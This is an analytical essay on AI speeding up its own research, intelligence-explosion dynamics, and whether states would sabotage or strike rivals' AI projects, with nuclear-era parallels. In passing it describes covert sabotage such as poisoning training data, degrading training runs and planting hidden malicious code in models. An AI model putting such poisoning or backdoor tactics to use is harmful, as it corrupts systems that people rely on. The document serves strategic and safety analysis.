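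Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

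The two statements can both be true, because AI might let a company release models more often without making each year's progress larger. If they conflict, the October report deserves more weight, since it was based on a measured trend. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used different indexes, so some of the difference may come from how they measured progress.

The people with the best access also disagree about when the acceleration became important. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. AI was probably speeding up research at one leading company by late 2026, but the evidence that it was doing so throughout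 the industry is weaker.

### The case for bottlenecks

When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up by less. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it eight times as fast. A month's work then takes 0.56 of a month, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast until AI also helped with the other half. Thomas Kwa of METR has analysed what the eightfold increase implies for research, but some of his colleagues dispute his assumptions.

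Anthropic thinks AI that can build its own successor without people is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

Experiments may be a tighter constraint than code. An AI might propose a hundred promising changes to a training method in an afternoon, but someone has to test them on real chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

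labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI. Doubling it while computing power stays the same makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, so labour alone would have to increase about 3.5-fold to double the pace. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 percent, compared with METR's estimate of 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used for experiments.

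The formula may overstate what labour can do alone. It assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but in practice an idea that nobody can test may be of little use. If research needed chips and labour in fixed proportions, adding AI researchers without more chips would eventually stop helping.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's finding is more credible because it saw more of the relevant data than its critics did. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets, so other researchers can't check it.

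If computing power is the main bottleneck, the leader can compound its advantage only as fast as it can add chips. The lead would grow more slowly and be easier to see coming, since data centres take time to build and use a lot of electricity. But the richer state would also have an advantage in every round. The competition would look more like Huntington's quantitative race, in which a state that has fallen well behind will probably never recover.

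### An intelligence explosion

The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor and progress becomes very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Expert opinion is weak evidence about something that has never happened, but it shows that many experts take the idea seriously.

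Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what an explosion would require. Many models start from the equation

rate of improvement = k × A^r

where A is the ability of the AI and k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than that. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody in the field seems to expect literal infinity. They think that the equation might describe a long stretch of real progress before something stops it.

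In one version of the model, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers contribute when many work at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Better AI provides more researchers because more efficient systems can do more work on the same chips. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and an explosion follows.

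Ord objects that such equations treat improvement as continuous, when each improvement takes time. An AI has to design its successor, and somebody has to train that successor before it can start designing the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into a year, and a singularity is impossible however large each improvement is.

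An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling could take less than three months, speed would stay finite, growing 16-fold a year once doublings reached that limit.

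The minimum time for an improvement probably varies greatly with the kind of improvement. According to Ord, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can improve the software around a model within seconds, but such changes probably soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion might pass through several phases. Progress would begin at the pace of human researchers. It would speed up as AI took over more of their work, until the research was fully automated and the generation time stopped falling. It would then continue at a high but steady rate of growth. Finally, it would slow as it approached a ceiling, which could come from the limits of chips, training data or the method itself.

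In this account, a state that is behind faces its greatest danger in the middle period, when AI ability grows fastest, because a lead of the same length then gives the leader a much larger advantage. If a rival follows the same path seven months later, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as the rival while ability doubles once a year, and about 11 times as capable when it doubles every two months. The two are equal again once both reach the same ceiling.

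Equality would return only if the rival could keep improving its AI. The leader might use the middle phase to turn its temporary lead into a lasting advantage. The two states' AI might also level off at different capabilities, since Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stall early because of limitations in the AI that started it. If the trailing state started with a poor model, it could remain permanently weaker even if nobody interfered with it.

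Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Growth that speeds up from 10 to 20 to 30 percent a month need not be approaching a singularity, even if it looks that way. Whether progress looks steady or exponential also depends on the scale. Computer chess has improved steadily in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The length of tasks that AI can complete is a poor guide too, because it could become unlimited on a narrow set of tasks while the AI remained worse than people at others.

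Measuring a lead in months avoids the problem of scale, because the date when a rival matches an earlier model doesn't depend on the scale used for the scores. But it doesn't show how much stronger the leader is in the meantime. If research sped up tenfold, a state seven months behind would lack progress that used to take nearly six years.

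## Whether attacking a rival's AI projects would pay

A government that can't speed up its own AI research may try to slow its rival's. A state that is behind would attack to stop the other side's lead from becoming permanent, and a state that is ahead would attack to keep its technology to itself for longer. Either attack would mostly just delay the rival. The value of that delay depends on the length of the lead, how fast the rival recovers and what it does in return.

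### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most widely discussed argument about such attacks comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance. Each power can sabotage the other's AI projects, so a bid for dominance would probably fail. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

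Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A government would start with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where. It could then turn to covert sabotage. Blackmailed insiders might tamper with training data, for example, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the government could launch open cyberattacks to disable a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. Missile strikes on data centres are a further step, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think they would probably be unnecessary. In dire circumstances a state might threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

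The argument assumes that a lead of months could be decisive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base this on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, likewise thinks that during a rapid intelligence explosion a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. If progress never becomes that fast, or if the state behind can copy it almost as quickly, that state has much less reason to attack.

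The other main assumption is that AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government could fix some of this, but doing so would take time and money away from its AI programme, and its rival could sabotage the work before it was finished.

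Oscar Delaney of IAPS separates two claims that readers of the proposal often confuse: a forecast that fear of sabotage will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that governments make this stand-off more orderly because it is the safest available path. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad, since states may sabotage each other whether or not anyone advises it.

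### Whether the threat would work

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects was credible. As Mazarr restates their reasoning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. China faces a further problem, according to Delaney, because its long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads and the United States apparently could not tell that an approaching one was conventional.

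Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that many forms of sabotage are less drastic than a missile strike, and that intelligence agencies already routinely prepare cyberattacks on rivals. This is a good answer, but the attacks a government could most believably threaten are also the ones whose damage the victim could repair soonest.

Another objection concerns timing. Mazarr sees no obvious moment at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack, and doubts that intelligence reports about it would be reliable enough to start a war over. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, worries that an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without people, might take only days or weeks. He fears that a rival would notice too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have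 the process taking months to years, and that a large fleet of AIs working this way would be a clear enough reason to intervene. They add that a threat can deter without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

AI takes over research gradually, as part of normal business. This makes the power grid a poor comparison, because someone has to decide to cause a blackout. METR found that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic but still needed people for the most important parts of training. A company could move from there to full automation without any single step that looked like a provocation. A rival would then have to choose between attacking on thin evidence and waiting for strong evidence, by which time the lead might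 be too large.

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that halted its programme would lose about as much as one whose programme was destroyed. Abecassis made a similar objection. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and racing for it carries an 80 percent chance of an attack that ruins the project. Racing is still worth 20 on average, while stopping is worth nothing. To change the decision, the attacker would have to threaten more than 25 in additional harm, or offer something worth more than 20 in return for restraint, perhaps a promise to limit its own AI programme.

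Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real but fall well short of stopping the project, and a government that expected only these might still fear being left behind.

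Peter Wildeford and Delaney objected that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a victim who can identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because it works by disabling the dangerous project. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, though by the definitions used here it is prevention.

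Mazarr thinks the difference from nuclear deterrence makes MAIM more dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war largely because neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side would keep a first strike permanently ready while watching the other's research for signs that it was time to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Their response is partly right, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments under any doctrine. But a doctrine of sabotage would encourage both sides to plant malicious software in advance. Rendall and colleagues warn that after a secret cyberattack, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

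The most important disagreement is about how large a lead can become. Wildeford and Delaney observed that American and Chinese AI seemed only months apart, which made a decisive advantage doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a gap of that size into an enormous one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with years of testing and manufacturing before some of its benefits appear. If so, no single moment would give either side complete control.

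In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney puts the chance that a sole owner of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50 percent. One reader, who had spent part of the year investigating the same question, replied that it was below 10 percent. Under the strike condition worked out earlier, a state facing a seven-month lead and a moderate cost of war would attack if the chance of permanent defeat exceeded 14 percent, so it would attack on Delaney's estimate but not on the reader's.

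Delaney also estimated how likely the whole forecast is to come true. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent.

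The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China causes the delay and the United States does not back down, which would leave two nuclear powers in an escalating conflict. His estimates are personal judgements, and he notes that they depend on one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation. But they show that someone can find the logic of MAIM fairly persuasive and still expect it to fail quite often.

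Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis also doubted that governments would have the foresight to act. But Hendrycks and Khoja think Chinese analysts are as aware of AI's importance as American ones. Most reports that Mazarr knows of suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual, and think using AI matters as much as having the best model. An agency can prepare an attack even if its leaders never become frightened enough to order it.

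### Why the state ahead may be likelier to attack

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND looked at both kinds of attack. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised paper:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective different preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including a future in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger

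Burdette and Demelash judged war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms after applying this framework to three scenarios. One reason is that leaders would have to believe four things at once: that AGI was about to shift power decisively and irrevocably, that the rival was committed to their destruction, that force could prevent the shift, and that using force would not lead to a general war with the same result. War would be most likely if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they thought the change would be fast and the first state to adopt AGI would stay ahead.

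Their variables also suggest some reasons why they found war to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than war to prevent one. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly must act on a forecast. AGI might also make an attack more effective, through better hacking or intelligence, and might protect the attacker from some of the retaliation. A state that is behind would be attacking a rival that was growing stronger, while its own means of attack improved more slowly.

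A state facing a rival's AI monopoly may fear losing its independence. That is a larger loss than a state suffers when its own monopoly ends, since it returns to a rough equality it has lived with before. Which state is more likely to attack therefore depends on whether leaders respond more to the size of a danger or to their chances of removing it without heavy losses. For two nuclear powers, the chance of success probably matters more, since a government can fear subordination and still see no attack that would prevent it.

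The first version of the paper, which Burdette and Demelash posted on 2 May 2025, compares the likelihood of preventive wars. The abstract of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the likelihood of preventive attacks, and replaces preventive war with "preventive military action" in describing the framework and scenarios. The revised comparison is broader because an attack need not become a war. But in both versions Burdette and Demelash call only the probability of war low, so their work gives no reason to think that limited attacks are unlikely. It also doesn't conflict with Delaney's estimate, most of which probably comes from cyberattacks and covert sabotage.

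Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the paper that if war becomes likelier when leaders believe in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them might increase the danger. In RAND's scenario exercises, participants who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI did want a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

Uncertainty about the technology might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure, but it might also make the pressure to act especially strong, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on geopolitical risks in the race to AGI.

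### The CNAS study and the headlines about it

In late August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, examined these choices for the think tank CNAS. He divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is about to reach it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. The phases may blur together if AGI emerges gradually or in secret. In the study's summary, he recommends that the American government run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, but the summary does not call for military strikes.

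Press reports were more dramatic. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, put strikes on Chinese data centres in the headline, although the summary mentioned only preparing drills. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 ran *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose title accuses the think tank of utter recklessness for proposing military strikes.

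华侨网, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures in the study. The military ones included strikes on data centres that train and run Chinese AGI, possibly before China had developed it. At an online event in early September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such action. Stokes thus went further than the study's summary but stopped well short of proposing an attack. He treated strikes as an extreme option for the government to study, taking into account the risk of a general war.

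William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres over how China might or might not use them later, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese article acknowledged that a think tank's study is not government policy. But a Chinese official who saw only the headlines would read that a former White House adviser wanted to bomb China's data centres, and might take that as a reason to prepare to attack first.

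### What a delay buys

A short lead makes war less attractive, but it can make sabotage more attractive. If a rival is four months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months puts the attacker two months ahead. If the rival is two years ahead, the same delay leaves it eighteen months ahead, so the sabotage may make little difference. The next table shows how these results change if the rival recovers in two months, or if it retaliates and sets the attacker back by three months.

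| Rival's lead before the attack | After a six-month delay | After a two-month delay | After a six-month delay and a three-month setback to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Attacker ahead by 2 | Rival ahead by 2 | Rival ahead by 1 |
| 7 months | Rival ahead by 1 | Rival ahead by 5 | Rival ahead by 4 |
| 24 months | Rival ahead by 18 | Rival ahead by 22 | Rival ahead by 21 |

Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones between 2023 and 2025, so delaying American models by six months would have almost closed the gap. But the victim of sabotage could benefit from it in the same way. If an attack turned a state's four-month lead into a two-month lag, the state could regain its lead by delaying its rival by six months. Two closely matched states could go on like this for some time, since each attack would give the other side a new reason to reply. If the delays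 were equal, neither state would gain anything, and both would have damaged data centres and a worse relationship.

A delay of six months may also be hard to achieve. A model can survive the destruction of the computers it runs on, because its owner can keep copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters typically takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If an attack interrupts a training run, a developer with other chips can resume from the last saved copy and might lose only hours or days of work.

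Spare computing power matters more. Suppose a country uses 40 percent of its AI computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. An attack that destroyed half of the total would leave enough for all the research, though the country would have to cut off most of its customers. An attack that destroyed 80 percent would halve the computing power available for research. If replacing the losses took a year and research slowed in proportion, the delay would be six months. Under the formula Tadepalli used, in which researchers' labour can partly make up for missing chips, the delay would be about three months.

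This example assumes that chips in different places are interchangeable, but a very large training run may need tens of thousands of closely connected chips, which only a few sites may have. The attacker could then cause a long delay by destroying those few sites. Hendrycks and Khoja assume something like this when they emphasise how large and exposed the leading data centres are, whereas Mazarr counts hundreds of targets. Both views may be right, because hitting the few largest sites would interrupt the current training run, but the attacker would have to hit many more to keep its rival from starting another.

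Covert sabotage avoids some of these difficulties. If a corrupted training run looks normal, its owner may keep paying for it for months, until the model performs badly, and the delay lasts as long as the deception. Delaney mentions an easier variant, in which China plants hidden malicious code in American models or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then not trust its own AI with military tasks. China would still be behind, but it would have less to fear from the American lead until the Americans had checked their systems.

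A state that relies on copying could also harm itself by attacking the leader. If an attack stopped American companies from releasing better models for six months, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil. A state that overtook its rival through sabotage would then have to make advances itself, which is usually slower than copying them.

A state that is ahead can extend its lead by delaying its rival. A six-month delay makes a four-month lead two and a half times as long, but a two-year lead only a quarter longer. The extra time is worth most if it is just enough for the state to turn AI into a lasting military advantage. If that takes eighteen months and the state is seven months ahead, two six-month delays would give it the time it needs.

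Without conversion, the state ahead would have to keep attacking. If each attack delayed the rival by six months, holding a monopoly for five extra years would take ten attacks. If each attack carried a 2 percent chance of starting a major war, the total risk would be about 18 percent. At 5 percent per attack, it would be about 40 percent. The delays would also wear off as the rival copied the leader's progress. In the earlier example where copying outweighed feedback, half of any extra gap disappeared within seven months. And the state ahead would have to stop every country capable of building AGI, which may mean more than one rival.

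### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have tried several times to delay a rival's technology by force, most often to stop the rival from getting nuclear weapons. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. France never replaced it, so Iraq lost that route to a bomb. But Iraq began a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably within a few years of a weapon. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer, partly because Osirak was under international inspection and poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons.

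Stuxnet was a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. In 2009 and 2010 it made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. Some American officials thought it had set the programme back eighteen months to two years, but outside analysts pointed out that Iran's production of enriched uranium had hardly fallen.

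In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In an early assessment, American military intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. Inspectors could not establish what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran could have moved before the attack. By March 2026 Iran and the United States were in open conflict again.

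| Attack | What it destroyed | What remained | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | A reactor | Scientists, money and a stronger motive | Disputed, possibly none |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Most of the plant and the ability to repair it | Almost nothing to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Much of its enrichment capacity | Expertise, and possibly the enriched uranium | A few months to two years |

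Delays of this length would matter much more in AI. Israel already had nuclear weapons, so slowing Iraq or Iran only postponed the loss of its regional monopoly. In AI, a two-year delay would put the victim well behind. Even a delay as short as the lower estimates for Iran, if imposed on the United States, would offset a good part of its lead over China.

But a state would probably find it harder to delay a leading AI programme that long. An enrichment plant contains specialised equipment with few substitutes, while a large AI power has many data centres and can move chips from commercial work to research. Model files could also go missing, as uranium has in Iran, and unlike uranium they can be copied. Iraq put more into its nuclear programme after the 1981 attack on Osirak, which suggests that an attack can also make the victim try harder. A Chinese government that regarded AGI as one priority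 among several might likewise make it the first priority after an American strike.

Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, when China could not retaliate that way either, but decided against it. An attack on Chinese or American data centres today would be far riskier, so the cases of Iraq and Iran probably make such attacks look more acceptable to governments than they are.

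### Data centres as targets in war

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Delaney had argued that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects were less likely because they were far outside what governments considered acceptable. The Iranian attacks weaken that argument, at least for countries already at war.

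These attacks are weaker evidence about an attack meant to stop a lead. The targets were commercial cloud facilities in third countries, and damaging them could not have delayed the next American model by much. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests a more plausible motive for such attacks, which is to impose costs on a rival. An attacker with that aim needs only to cause expensive damage, without finding the most important training run or destroying most of the rival's chips.

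American companies could make both kinds of attack easier by building their largest data centres abroad. Striking a site in the Gulf would be less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than striking one in Texas, and the attacker might expect Washington to treat it as part of a regional conflict. Delaney thinks attacks on AI facilities in the United States would also seem less outlandish if the two powers were already fighting over Taiwan. The strongest deterrent, fear of starting a war, would be gone, so a state that would never start a war over AI might still attack its rival's AI programme during a war that began for another reason.

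### Stealing or imitating instead

For a state that is behind, theft is often a better choice than sabotage. Stealing the files of a model seven months ahead would gain it as much as sabotage that delayed its rival by seven months. Theft also does not damage the victim's property, and the victim may never notice it. Delaney lists China's confidence that it can copy its rival's models as one of the main reasons it might not attack at all, though he adds that a shortage of computing power could keep China behind even with the same models.

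Stokes recommends that the United States steal the technology if China reaches AGI first, but according to 华侨网 he admitted that the American government has not spent decades organising itself to steal technology in this way. China might therefore have a better alternative to an attack if it fell behind than the United States would in the same position.

Sabotage can also interfere with theft. A spy inside an AI company can copy each new model as it appears, but may lose that access the first time he damages something, because the company will look for whoever did it. A government would have to choose between one delay and a continuing supply of secrets. The secrets are probably worth more while its rival is only a few months ahead. That could change if the rival began a rapid intelligence explosion and the government no longer believed it could keep up by copying.

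Some governments might want to stop superintelligence because they fear that nobody could control it. Theft would not help them, since it would only add another dangerous project. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows narrowly targeted airstrikes on a state that persists in building it, as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. The other parties would agree not to obstruct reasonable action, and would review it afterwards to prevent abuse. Such an attacker needs to delay its victim long enough for countries to agree on something better, but does not need to get ahead itself, so it could see value in slowing a project whether that project was four months or two years ahead.

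The leading state can't use theft to preserve its monopoly, because it already has the technology. It can guard its files, keep its best models off the market and restrict its rival's supply of chips. If those measures fail and the rival is about to catch up, the leading state has few choices left other than to attack or to accept that its monopoly will end. This may be another reason to expect, as Burdette and Demelash do, that the leading state would be more likely to attack than its rival.

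## Using a lead for coercion or war before it ends

A state that expects its AI lead to end could also use it for gains outside AI. It might demand that its rival withdraw troops or sign a treaty, or it might seize disputed territory while its forces are superior. In the earlier worked example, a state with a temporary advantage was tempted to fight if war would do it little enough harm, because the balance would later shift back. Two countries faced such a choice in the 1940s. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not attack the Soviet Union. Japan expected its navy to fall far behind the American one within three years, and it went to war.

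### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Nobody in Washington knew how long it would last, and Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says predictions of its length were crucial in driving policy. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected another country to catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

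Several prominent people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, said that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it presented its demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, this logic meant that Stalin's Soviet Union deserved a preventive war just as Hitler's Germany had.

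The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to pressure the Soviet Union into accepting a form of world government, and scholars still disagree about what he was proposing. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly advocated a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* presents his proposal as a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. The two readings differ less than they seem, because if the Soviet Union had refused, the United States would have had to attack or admit it was bluffing.

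American officers thought along similar lines. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but leaders often advocated it in cryptic terms because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

The American atomic monopoly was also much weaker than the term suggests. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and about fifty in mid-1948. A team needed about two days to assemble one, and only some thirty bombers could carry them in 1948. In May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. During such attacks, the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe. A government that expected the monopoly to last several more years also had little reason to start such a war at once.

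By mid-1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five. American superiority was therefore far more usable just after the nuclear monopoly ended than during it, and calls for war grew louder. Time's *Background For War* reported that Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had spoken of "a war of aggression for peace". The Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying that, if ordered, he could break up Russia's five atomic bases in a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

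NSC 68 also rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. *America's Cold Warrior* describes how a team under the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote this secret strategy paper between February and April 1950. It argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked one repugnant. It recommended rapid rearmament instead. Preventive war came up again under President Eisenhower. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, told him that a proposal of this kind was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation had been founded", and Vermont Public's *Preempt or Prevent* recounts that Eisenhower again refused. However, General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command got permission to plan a pre-emptive attack in case the Soviet Union began preparing a first strike, since the CIA thought those preparations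 would take a month.

In "A 'Wasting Asset'", an article from the late 1980s, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the shifting nuclear balance of 1949 to 1954. He found that American officials took preventive war more seriously than most historians had assumed, and that although they never started such a war, their belief that the balance was shifting affected policy. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, American leaders avoided widening the conflict, partly because they felt unready for a general war. By 1953 rearmament had made them more confident and more willing to escalate. An expected change in power can thus alter how much risk a government accepts in a dispute about something else.

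The United States made few identifiable gains from its atomic monopoly. At a conference in London in September 1945, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked US Secretary of State James Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes joked that he would pull it out if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov kept stalling, and the conference ended without agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and Czechoslovak communists seized power with Soviet support in February 1948. Stalin had also given the Soviet bomb project top priority within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima.

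In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry them. The blockade continued for another ten months, though the Soviet Union did not shoot at the aircraft supplying the city, perhaps partly because it feared the bomb. The American monopoly on the bomb may also have given Western Europeans the confidence to rebuild and to form the NATO alliance in April 1949. If so, the monopoly's most lasting benefit to the United States came from reassuring its friends, because the alliance continued after the monopoly ended.

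### Japan in 1941

Naval treaties limited Japan to 60 percent of American battleship tonnage until the end of 1936. By late 1941 Japan's entire fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one. Because the United States had to guard two oceans, Japan was stronger in the Pacific, with ten aircraft carriers to the Americans' three.

This advantage was about to disappear. In July 1940, after the fall of France, the US Congress had voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall to 65 percent of the American one in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. The American buildup was the kind of late rush to catch up that Huntington considered dangerous.

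Japan faced an earlier deadline because of oil. The United States supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil and cut it off in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The Japanese navy had enough for perhaps two years. At a conference in October, its chief of staff, Nagano Osami, complained that the fleet was burning 400 tons an hour and demanded a quick decision. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to make concessions in China, where it had been fighting since 1937. In November the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, said he feared that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it just sat tight.

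Japan planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands, and fight until the Americans grew tired and negotiated. The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December was supposed to keep the American fleet away in the meantime. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who devised the attack, had warned in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would happen afterwards.

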